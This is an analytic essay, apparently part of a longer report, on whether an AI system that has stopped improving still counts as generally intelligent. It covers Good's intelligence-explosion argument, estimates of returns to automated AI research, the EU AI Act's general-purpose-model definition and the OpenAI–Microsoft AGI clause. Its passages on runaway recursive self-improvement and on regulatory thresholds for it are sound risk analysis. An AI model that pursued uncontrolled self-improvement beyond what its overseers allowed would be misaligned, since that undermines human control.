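Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, separates two quantities that the argument about stored skills runs together. One is adaptive reach, a system's average chance of success across a chosen set of environments. The other is acquisition efficiency:

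acquisition efficiency = gain in useful structure ÷ energy dissipated while learning

"Useful structure" means information inside the system that helps it predict and control what matters to its goals. Djordjevic concludes that a trained system that is no longer learning has "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence", because it gains no new useful structure but may still hold a great deal of it and succeed in many environments.

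"Stored skills" can mean a rule that covers new situations or a list that doesn't. In Djordjevic's example, three agents each see two binary digits, only one of which determines the right action. One agent learns the rule, another memorises all four combinations, and the third stores only the irrelevant digit. The first two get every training case right. Djordjevic estimated the agents' reach across 1,000 environments with different amounts of irrelevant detail, and the first scored 1.00, the second 0.54 and the third 0. If all three stopped learning, they would have the same acquisition efficiency, but the first would still handle unfamiliar cases perfectly.

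The distinction is a better defence of a system that has stopped learning than of one that cannot learn, because Djordjevic's full definition of intelligence includes the capacity to acquire useful structure as well as to use it. The steady learner keeps this capacity during a month with nothing new to learn, while the forgetful system has it only within a session.

Self-improvement also involves how the rate of learning changes. Suppose three systems can each do 50 jobs on the day they arrive.

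| System | New jobs learned in each of five years | Jobs it can do after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting learning | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50 |
| Steady learner | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 70 |
| Self-improving learner | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 80 |

All three systems are equal on the first day by the capability criterion. The learning criterion requires the yearly figures to be above zero, and the self-improvement criterion requires, roughly, that they rise. The steady learner can do 20 more jobs after five years, but its general ability is flat because it is no better than before at learning the next one.

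### When the work changes

A system can also fall behind while its abilities stay the same, because the work changes. Tax rules change, clients switch to new software, and new kinds of documents appear. Burnell and colleagues call learning vital for adapting to such changes, and some critics conclude that a system with fixed abilities cannot stay general for long.

How quickly it falls behind depends on how well it copes with new tasks. Assume, purely for illustration, that a system can do 95 per cent of office tasks when it arrives and needs 80 per cent to count as general. Each year, new tasks replace a random 5 per cent of the existing ones. If the system can do a share p of the new tasks, the share of current tasks it can do after t years is:

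s(t) = p + (0.95 − p) × 0.95ᵗ

The first 0.95 is the starting share, and the second is the proportion of tasks that survive each year.

| System | Start | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do no new tasks (p = 0) | 95% | 81% | 74% | 57% | 34% |
| Works out 70% of new tasks from instructions (p = 0.7) | 95% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| Steady learner, masters 95% of new tasks (p = 0.95) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

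A system that can do only the tasks its developers prepared it for falls below the pass mark in the fourth year. A system that can follow unfamiliar instructions but keeps nothing between sessions stays above it until the eighteenth. A system that keeps learning, but never learns any faster, doesn't fall below it at all. Obsolescence is therefore a good reason to want a system that learns, but not a reason to want one that improves itself. Regular updates from developers would also keep a system current, and the first two systems fall behind because they don't get any.

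Becoming obsolete doesn't show that a system was never general. A bookkeeper who woke from a fifty-year coma would not know how to use modern accounting software, but nobody would conclude that she had lacked general intelligence in 1976. She could learn the software, though, while a system that cannot retain what it learns could not. The comparison therefore supports the generality of a system that can keep learning more strongly than that of one that cannot.

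*The Relativity of AGI* defines generality mathematically, relative to a stated distribution of tasks, so the same machine could be general for the work of 2026 and not for the work of 2036. It also proves that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can be enough to stop a system from counting as general. But if scores run from 0 to 1 and new tasks replace 1 per cent of the old ones, the average score can fall by at most 0.01, which matters only to a system that was barely passing. A slight change to every task at once could lower the average more.

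If the pace of change keeps rising, the steady learner will eventually need to improve itself to keep up. Suppose it can master new tasks amounting to 10 per cent of the total each year, while the share of tasks replaced each year starts at 5 per cent and doubles every three years. After three years it needs all its learning capacity to keep up, and from then on it falls behind. This might happen if other AI systems sped up technological change. But people would fall behind too, and it would be odd to say that they had stopped being generally intelligent because machines had made their jobs change faster.

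### Good's argument from machine design

A more direct route to self-improvement starts from the fact that people design AI. The best-known version of this argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Since machine design is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones.

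That definition starts far above human level, but Good (1962) had described a version that starts lower. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the cost, and a "baby Newton" for only a little more. They could then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

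Good was predicting what capable machines would do, not defining generality. Using his prediction as a test of generality requires a further argument. If a human-level system can do whatever people can, and people can improve AI, then a system that cannot improve AI is not at human level. By this reasoning, a system that stops improving must have some weakness that the tests missed.

Most adults could not improve a leading AI model, so a system that matched them might stop improving without having any hidden weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a definition under which high-level machine intelligence can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system could meet that definition and still be very bad at AI research. A definition that required more would exclude most people, which is the complaint in the essay *if your agi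 definition excludes most humans it sucks*.

The argument has more force against a system that matches trained adults at every desk job, because AI research is a desk job and such a system should be able to do it. But one researcher rarely transforms a leading model alone, and how much a system can achieve depends heavily on how many copies of it run at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. That many copies might transform the pace of progress, which a single copy would barely change, even though each would be no more intelligent than the single copy.

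More copies cannot always make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects the idea that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A million copies of a system at the level of an average graduate might therefore fail at research that a few copies of an expert-level system could do.

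### Research without returns

Even a system with expert skill might find little to improve in itself. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If k had stayed below 1, the reaction would have died away.

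In an AI that improves itself, k would be the ratio of each gain to the one before it. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100 on some scale and its first redesign adds 10.

| k | Ability after 10 redesigns | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 259 | None |

When k is 0.5, the system can redesign itself forever without passing 120. After a few rounds, anyone testing it would see a plateau, although it is better at research than when it started.

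Yudkowsky argues that returns would be high, but he also describes a scenario in which they are not. Engineers build an AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it does much less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one. Few people would call that AI narrow. Good's premises lead to an explosion only if something like what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis is also true. This thesis holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether it does depends on how hard AI research is, as well as on how general the researcher is.

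Recent estimates do not settle the matter. Chan and colleagues measure the returns to research effort with a number, r. Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at such levels after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But other limits may slow it, such as the computing power that experiments need and the time that training takes, which is three months or more for some runs.

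Tadepalli calculates one rate of return for capability and another for efficiency, and the lower one determines the outcome. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. In the long run, a return of 1.07 would make progress about 5 per cent faster with each doubling of cumulative research, while 0.45 would make it about 32 per cent slower. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which hold the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. The true chance could well be lower, because the model leaves out limits on the computing power available for experiments and training.

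A return below 1 slows progress without stopping it, so the maxed-out system is an extreme case. Still, these estimates show that a stall is only weak evidence that a system can't do expert AI research. Suppose an observer gives a system a 50 per cent chance of being able to do such research. She expects to see no noticeable improvement 50 per cent of the time if it can, and 95 per cent if it can't. After seeing a stall, she should lower the probability that it can from 50 to about 34 per cent (0.25 ÷ 0.725). She would learn more by testing its research directly, as TasteVal does.

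It is also unsafe to infer that a system will improve itself because it can do AI research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that AI systems' growing role in research does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. At most, Good's argument shows that a human-level system should be able to do AI research. Concluding that the system will improve itself requires the further assumption that this research will succeed.

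### Is generality all-or-nothing?

The AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar expectation by arguing, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a set of rules for manipulating data either has or lacks. In Ruthenis's view, minds likewise either can form concepts for any new situation and plan with them, or can only combine routines they already have.

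Ruthenis put the language models of the time in the second group. If a user says that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a model answers 2, although it has probably never seen that variable before. Ruthenis saw this as inserting new information into an existing arithmetic routine, and suggested that the models did everything else in much the same way, with more abstract routines.

The all-or-nothing view offers a reason to doubt that a system would stop at human level. Developers may give a system far more computing power and training than general intelligence requires. If so, Ruthenis expects it to go from first reasoning generally to far exceeding human ability within a few steps of a single training run. But Ruthenis also allows that an AGI might stall slightly above human level.

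As a way of classifying systems, the view supports counting one that has stopped improving as general. According to Ruthenis, minds with general intelligence are all equally general, and differ in such things as how much computing power their general reasoning gets and how often habits override it. A system that stops at human level would then be just as general as one that keeps improving. As an example of a long plateau, Ruthenis notes that humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after their brains had reached modern size. Anyone who took rapid progress as the sign of general intelligence would have concluded that those humans lacked it.

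A defender could reply that a stalled AI never had the special property. That might be true, but Ruthenis thinks the property is very difficult to detect from outside in anything short of a superintelligence, so a stall can't show that it was missing. The comparison with Turing-completeness is also weaker than it looks. It shows that some important properties are all-or-nothing, but ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades without being intelligent, and many researchers treat generality as a matter of degree.

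The wiki page *general intelligence* helps explain why people who believe in a single general ability often also believe in rapid self-improvement. If many kinds of work depend on the same underlying problems, getting better at those problems improves all of that work at once. But the page treats the two beliefs as separate. An AI could far surpass people by running much faster, even if its methods of reasoning were no better than theirs and it went through no cycle of self-improvement.

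### Unplugging the computer

The blocked system creates a problem for any definition that requires actual improvement. Suppose it has been using rented computers to raise its general ability by 1 per cent a month, and on Tuesday the company stops paying for them. Its weights and notes are the same as on Monday, and it does every job as well as before. Under a strict self-improvement criterion, it still stops being general on Tuesday, and it becomes general again if the company pays the bill on Wednesday.

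This is a strange result for a classification. A surgeon keeps her skill when a strike closes the hospital. For a similar reason, Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they could do, even if they are not deployed.

A defender of the criterion could reply that a system only needs to be able to improve itself, which is all Peter Voss required. This reply is reasonable, and the other criteria need it too. A computer without power cannot draft contracts, but nobody thinks a power cut refutes the capability criterion. The unplugging argument therefore defeats the requirement that a system keep improving, such as a requirement that κ stay above some level, but not the weaker requirement that it be able to improve.

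The weaker demand is also hard to specify, because it isn't clear under what conditions the system must be able to improve. The ordinary conditions for drafting contracts are fairly clear, namely electricity, the client's documents and a reasonable amount of time, but self-improvement has no comparable standard. With enough computing power, even a fairly weak system might find a better design by trying changes at random. The blocked system fails again if it can use only the computers it already has, but the same software would count as a general intelligence if it were allowed much more computing power. The maxed-out system would fail with any amount of computing power because, like AIXI, it has no better design to find.

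The unplugging argument works only for changes in a system's circumstances. If the company deletes the software that the steady learner uses to store new skills, it has changed the system itself, and it may be reasonable to change our judgment about whether the system is general. With AI, it is often unclear which kind of change has been made. For example, switching off a learner's file of notes could be like closing the surgeon's hospital or like operating on her brain.

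### Could a definition leave out human beings?

The wiki page *general intelligence* mentions the possible position that self-programming minds are generally intelligent and human brains are not, though its author had never seen anyone take it. Chojecki's scale comes close to this position, because no person could reach its highest level.

A definition can exclude people and still be useful. In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen applies four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for scientific concepts that replace everyday ones. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, simple and fruitful, which means useful for stating general laws. In Carnap's example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one that excluded them. The new concept matched ordinary speech less well but was more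 useful to science.

A defender of the self-improvement criterion could similarly argue that systems that raise their own ability may behave so differently from all others that they deserve their own concept. But the zoologists' concept still covered most of what people had called fish, as Carnap's first test requires. A strict self-improvement criterion would exclude every human, even though the everyday idea of general intelligence came from human intelligence.

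Researchers can also keep a separate name for self-improving systems, such as "Recursive AI". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines its subject as AI that, once created, can improve itself autonomously and continually, and do so better than its creators could. The system must, among other things, produce its own training signal and choose how to learn from it. Neither condition concerns the range of tasks, so a program that improves only at chess could satisfy both.

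## Definitions with legal effect: the EU AI Act and the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

Laws and contracts sometimes have to settle borderline cases that philosophers can leave open. The European Union's AI Act uses a definition of general-purpose AI to decide which companies must document their models. OpenAI and Microsoft once made part of their partnership depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Neither definition requires self-improvement. Because generality is hard to measure, the EU relies in practice on computing power, and the two companies reportedly agreed on a test based on profit.

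### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

A company that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to other companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

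This is a capability criterion. The word "competently" recalls the Competent level in DeepMind's table, but the Act gives no percentile and doesn't compare the model with people. It also doesn't require the model to keep learning after release. All five versions of the plateaued office system would therefore contain a general-purpose model, even years after they stopped improving.

### Computing power as a substitute for breadth

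The Act does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks is not feasible and instead offer an indicator that companies can check themselves. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations on a computer chip, and if it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

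Training compute roughly reflects model size multiplied by the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment. A model with one billion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion words and fragments (6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³). The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission thinks no other kind of output allows such a wide range of uses.

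The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP and had no condition about outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the threshold because the smaller models among its draft examples came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The new threshold is still low enough that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's July 2025 article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

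The indicator is not decisive. A model that meets it can still be too narrow, and a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines give these examples, among others, and assume that each specialised model can do only its own job:

| What the model does | Training, in FLOP | Meets the indicator | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
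| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Generates music from prompts that include the lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Models the weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The transcription model produces text and used ten times the threshold amount of computing, but it can perform only one task. The chess example is consistent with DeepMind's classification of AlphaZero as narrow. In both cases the classification depends on the range of tasks the system can perform, and officials can use the computing figure only to identify which models to examine. In a disputed case they would still have to decide what counts as a wide range of tasks, even though the indicator was meant to make that unnecessary.

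The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy and may use benchmarks in future. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes doing this by testing models in four cognitive domains and combining the results into a single measure of generality. One domain covers conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, so the proposal would add part of the learning criterion to the legal test.

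### Updates, modifications and the most advanced models

Under the EU guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general capabilities. Anything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as further development of the same model. A company could therefore keep improving a model for years, and the law would still treat it as one model. This would presumably hold even if the company had the model retrain itself, because the rule depends on who is responsible for the work, regardless of who or what thought of the improvement.

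Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The indicator is again computing power, and the modification must use more than a third of the amount used in the original training. If the original training used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls well below this threshold. A clever modification could make a model much more capable without reaching the threshold, but officials could still apply the underlying standard of significant change.

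The Act has a stricter class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model in this class must usually have "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, and the Commission can add other models to the class. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

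The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as AI improves. A model released in 2032 might therefore not be among the most advanced, even if an equally capable model was in 2026. If the later model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its provider would have to persuade the Commission that the presumption was wrong, unless the Commission had raised the threshold by then. Falling behind could spare a model's provider some extra duties, but the model would still be general-purpose.

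Legislators amended the Act in 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes changes that include later deadlines for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control, and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. None of the changes it describes alters the definition of a general-purpose model. The duties on providers have applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the Commission could enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. The guidelines show how the Commission will interpret the definition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final ruling on what it means.

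### OpenAI, Microsoft and a declaration of AGI

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The term became commercially important through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019. J. E. Aguilera Briones traces the published terms in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and reports that OpenAI was initially the one to decide whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial interest in how it applied a definition it had written.

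In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The companies announced new terms in October 2025. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, until AGI arrived. OpenAI would still declare when that had happened, but it would no longer decide alone, because a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The agreement was still private, so outsiders could not read all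 of it or appeal.

In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments between the companies no longer depended on technological milestones. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't explain the change or state whether the panel still has a role, so it would be a guess to say the companies had found the AGI test unworkable. When OpenAI's president suggested in September that the company might have reached AGI, much less money depended on whether he was right than would have a year earlier.

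### How these tests treat a plateaued system that makes money

Suppose a company installs the plateaued office system for thousands of clients and earns $10 billion a year in profit.

By the charter's definition, the system's status depends on how people read "outperform" and "most". The system only matches trained adults in the quality of its work, though it may be faster and cheaper, and the charter doesn't specify whether that counts as outperforming them. Desk jobs would also have to make up most economically valuable work. If both conditions held, the system would be AGI even if it never improved. The version that forgets everything overnight would probably not qualify, because few employers would find its work more valuable than a person's.

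Under the profit test, if only money already earned counts, the system becomes AGI after ten years, although it can do nothing then that it couldn't do on the first day. If a competitor forces the company to halve its prices and profits fall to $5 billion a year, this takes twenty years. If the company gives the system away, the system never becomes AGI. A narrow program that only chose which advertisements to show could pass if it earned enough. The reported wording was about systems *capable* of generating the profits, so OpenAI might have been able to claim AGI before earning them, but that would have required forecasting prices, competition and demand.

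A profit test is a poor definition of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones similarly objects to economic definitions because a system can replace workers by being cheap and easy to copy, without matching human cognition. But a profit test is a reasonable term in an investment contract, because early investors want to know when they have received what they were owed, and profit is easier to check than general intelligence.

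The October 2025 announcement did not define AGI, so the panel's verdict would have depended on which definition it used. Experts who followed the charter would have judged the system by its work, while those who followed *A Definition of AGI* would also have considered whether it could store new memories. Neither definition requires a system to keep improving.

### Rules that target self-improvement directly

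A government can restrict AI that designs ever better AI without deciding what counts as general. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that the bill treats as precursors. According to Reason magazine, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, should be a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal has become law.

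A ban of the narrower kind could cover a program that designs better AI but can do nothing else. It would not cover the office system that learns new jobs at a constant rate, however many jobs it does. The blocked system, which could improve itself if its owners paid for the computing power, is harder to place, because a ban on the ability to self-improve would cover it but a ban on the process would not. A self-improvement criterion for generality requires the same choice. Banning the ability is more cautious, but officials would have to predict what a system could do under other conditions.

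Some companies have also set separate thresholds for self-improvement. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists it as a category of risk alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model would reach the highest threshold if it were a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Like Chojecki's κ, the second test measures a rate of improvement, and OpenAI would still have to work out how much of the progress came from the model rather than from OpenAI's staff and new chips.

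Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's own leaders make the final decisions under this framework, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but under its policy it publishes risk reports and a record of changes, and aims to bring in outside reviewers.

### What makes a definition usable

Aguilera Briones proposes judging definitions of AGI by how well they would work in a public decision, and rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria.

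| Criterion | What a good definition provides |
|---|---|
| A workable test | Competent testers can agree on whether a system has passed |
| Generality | The system must succeed across different domains that nobody can change to suit the result, or at tasks it was not prepared for |
| Autonomy | The definition states whether the system must set its own goals or may wait for instructions |
| Standard of comparison | It specifies which people, or what other standard, the system must match |
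| Stability | Old results still make sense after someone revises the test |

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who issues it, who can check it and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones keeps it separate because an author's profit from a definition doesn't make the definition wrong.

OpenAI's charter scores "partial" on all five criteria. For example, it uses human workers as the standard but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be or how much it may cost.

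Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that the generative AI of 2023 to 2025 was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a composite of arguments common in those years, not a quotation.

| Type of definition | Example | Was it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on selected tasks | A composite of popular definitions | Yes, if the selection is broad enough |
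| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of performance and breadth | DeepMind's table | Only at the "Emerging" level |
| Human mental abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | No |
| Efficiency in learning | Chollet's definition | No |

The same systems therefore count as general AI under some definitions and not others, even if everyone agrees on what they can do. The first and fourth definitions can both use a well-educated adult as the standard. But someone using the first can choose tasks at which the system does well, whereas the fourth requires it to match the adult in every ability, including memory. More test results would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over which results matter.

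New results can still change individual verdicts. The "no" in the last row was based on the 2025 ARC Prize competition, in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Models have since reached almost 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the 2025 result no longer counts against them.

The framework has had little testing. Aguilera Briones devised the criteria, chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people would give the same scores. The criteria also suit one purpose, reaching a public yes-or-no verdict. A rule meant to give early warning of danger could reasonably accept more false alarms.

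The tests in the law and the contract are workable because anyone with the records can count training operations or add up profits. But both are unsatisfactory because neither number measures breadth. The EU partly makes up for this by treating its number as a guide and allowing exceptions, but the reported profit test did neither.

The criteria also omit learning and self-improvement, though they require a definition to be clear about autonomy. A definition could score well on all five and still leave testers disagreeing about whether a system that forgets each day's work is general. A sixth criterion could easily require definitions to state whether a system must learn, how long it must retain what it learns, and whether its general ability must keep rising.

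OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their terms when these no longer suited them, but a country that adopts a definition from abroad may have no say in later revisions. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where the 19 countries in a regional AI index produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global AI investment. The paper argues that a country should be able to examine a shared definition, challenge it and refuse changes, but doesn't recommend that every country invent its own.

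### Should AGI be a research goal at all?

In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors respond to these disagreements more radically, arguing that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim. One reason is that a shared word makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't. Another is that a vague goal makes bad science easier, because almost any result can seem to support it. They also think that definitions that look purely technical conceal choices about which abilities are valuable. OpenAI's charter is open about its choice, but they object to using economic value as a substitute for scientific and social merit.

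Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that developers can use a tool's flexibility as a reason to put off deciding what it is for, which leaves them with harder work later. They call this generality debt. For example, a company might buy the office system because it can do anything, and only afterwards ask which decisions it should make and how anyone will check them. They also list eight things that "generality" means in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of inputs and success on data the model has not seen. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, involve more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals, and support several approaches at once.

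One reply is that a broad goal can be made specific, as Morris and colleagues did with their levels. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that the levels paper avoids giving a false impression of agreement. Also, someone who wants a system to handle unfamiliar work can't name all the tasks in advance, because the system would then be prepared for those particular tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the decades when most of the field neglected neural networks as a warning against everyone following one fashionable programme. But that neglect also shows that experts can be wrong about which projects deserve support, which is a reason to let some researchers pursue a broad aim whose uses nobody can yet list. A replacement for AGI as the field's goal would not necessarily be clearer. If the field needs a unifying goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting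 human beings", which is more appealing than AGI but at least as hard to test.

These replies justify keeping AGI as one goal among several, but not making it the goal of the whole field. That is compatible with much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. A team building a model to detect tumours in scans can define success by how many tumours the model finds and how many false alarms it raises, and would gain nothing from deciding whether the model was a step towards AGI.
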